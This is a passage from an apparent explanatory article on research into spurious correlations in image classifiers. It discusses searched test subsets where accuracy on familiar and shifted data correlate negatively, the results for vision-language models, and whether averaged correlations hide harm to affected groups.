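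They compared the subsets from their search with random subsets and with subsets of the images that models most often misclassified. Random subsets behaved like the full test set, with a correlation of 0.84 for 55,000 chest X-rays. The most often misclassified images gave a correlation of zero for subsets of up to 1,000, presumably because almost every model got all of them wrong. At 7,500 images their correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the subset from the search, and at 55,000 it was 0.84, the same as for random images. Hard images therefore show a weaker version of the reversal, but difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

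Neither comparison shows how large a subset the same search would find without a shift. The researchers could measure this by searching the familiar test images. If the search found equally large subsets there, new domains would explain little of the reversal. Teney and colleagues point out that a similar set of images, CIFAR-10-Neg, already exists for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

A subset is more convincing evidence of a spurious correlation if its images have something in common. In Terra Incognita, the search tended to leave out clear daylight pictures of bobcats and to select infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden animals. Among the chest X-rays, lung-lining conditions labelled "Pleural Other" were more common in the selected images (68%) than in the full set (61%). The share of X-rays with no abnormality barely changed, so the reversal does not come from selecting mostly healthy or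 mostly sick patients.

Nobody has identified what the selected Camelyon17 patches have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the dataset has too little information about each slide, and that models can use features people cannot see. They add that the original benchmarks do not explain which spurious correlations they contain either. This is fair, but other explanations remain possible. For example, the subsets might contain many patches with doubtful labels, since a more accurate model will contradict a wrong label more often.

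They also asked language models to describe how the selected pictures differed from the rest. The suggestions for Terra Incognita, such as frost, motion blur and glare, were plausible, but those for VLCS, a set of ordinary photographs, included X-ray images. The team concluded that this approach was not yet reliable.

The reversal did not appear in vision-language models that classified the images without any training on the datasets. On the selected images, these models' accuracy on familiar data correlated positively with their accuracy on shifted data in all five image datasets, with correlations from at least 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17.

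Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that such models resist spurious correlations. Both sets are unfamiliar to a model that trained on neither, so there is no reason to expect its accuracy on one to rise as its accuracy on the other falls. The public images may also have been in the models' pretraining data, which would make both sets familiar.

The result fits the idea that the other models learned misleading clues from their particular training domains. It is also some evidence against wrong labels as the main explanation, because wrong labels should lower the scores of accurate models of every kind. But it suggests that the subsets, which can reveal weaknesses in models trained on these datasets, may reveal little about a general-purpose model that a developer uses without modifying it.

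### Is a correlation that holds on average good enough?

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues the opposing view that a correlation is not spurious if it helps over the whole shifted test set. Wenzel and colleagues retrained many networks on different datasets and saw no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A hospital that must choose one chest X-ray model for all its patients has good reason to prefer the one with the fewest errors overall. The positive correlation of 0.85 suggests that this will usually be the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data, even if it does worse on some images.

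Salaudeen and colleagues answer that people in the affected group are still harmed. If a historical bias, such as a link between occupation and gender, appears in both the training and test data, a model that relies on it will score well on both. The average then makes the bias look harmless. An average over corruption types has the same weakness, but each type is named, so readers can look up its score.

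Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference version of their abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging, and in another version that it often is. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The correlation over the full test set is real, and it is useful for choosing a model if future images have the same mixture as the test set and all errors are about equally serious.

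A small change in the mixture of images can change which model does better. In the example with 100 images, the strong model leads by 75 to 70 because a fifth of the images are of a kind that only it gets right. If that share fell below about 16% and accuracy on each kind stayed the same, the weak model would make fewer errors. A developer who expects such a change needs separate results for different groups of patients or conditions, with enough images in each to compare the models.
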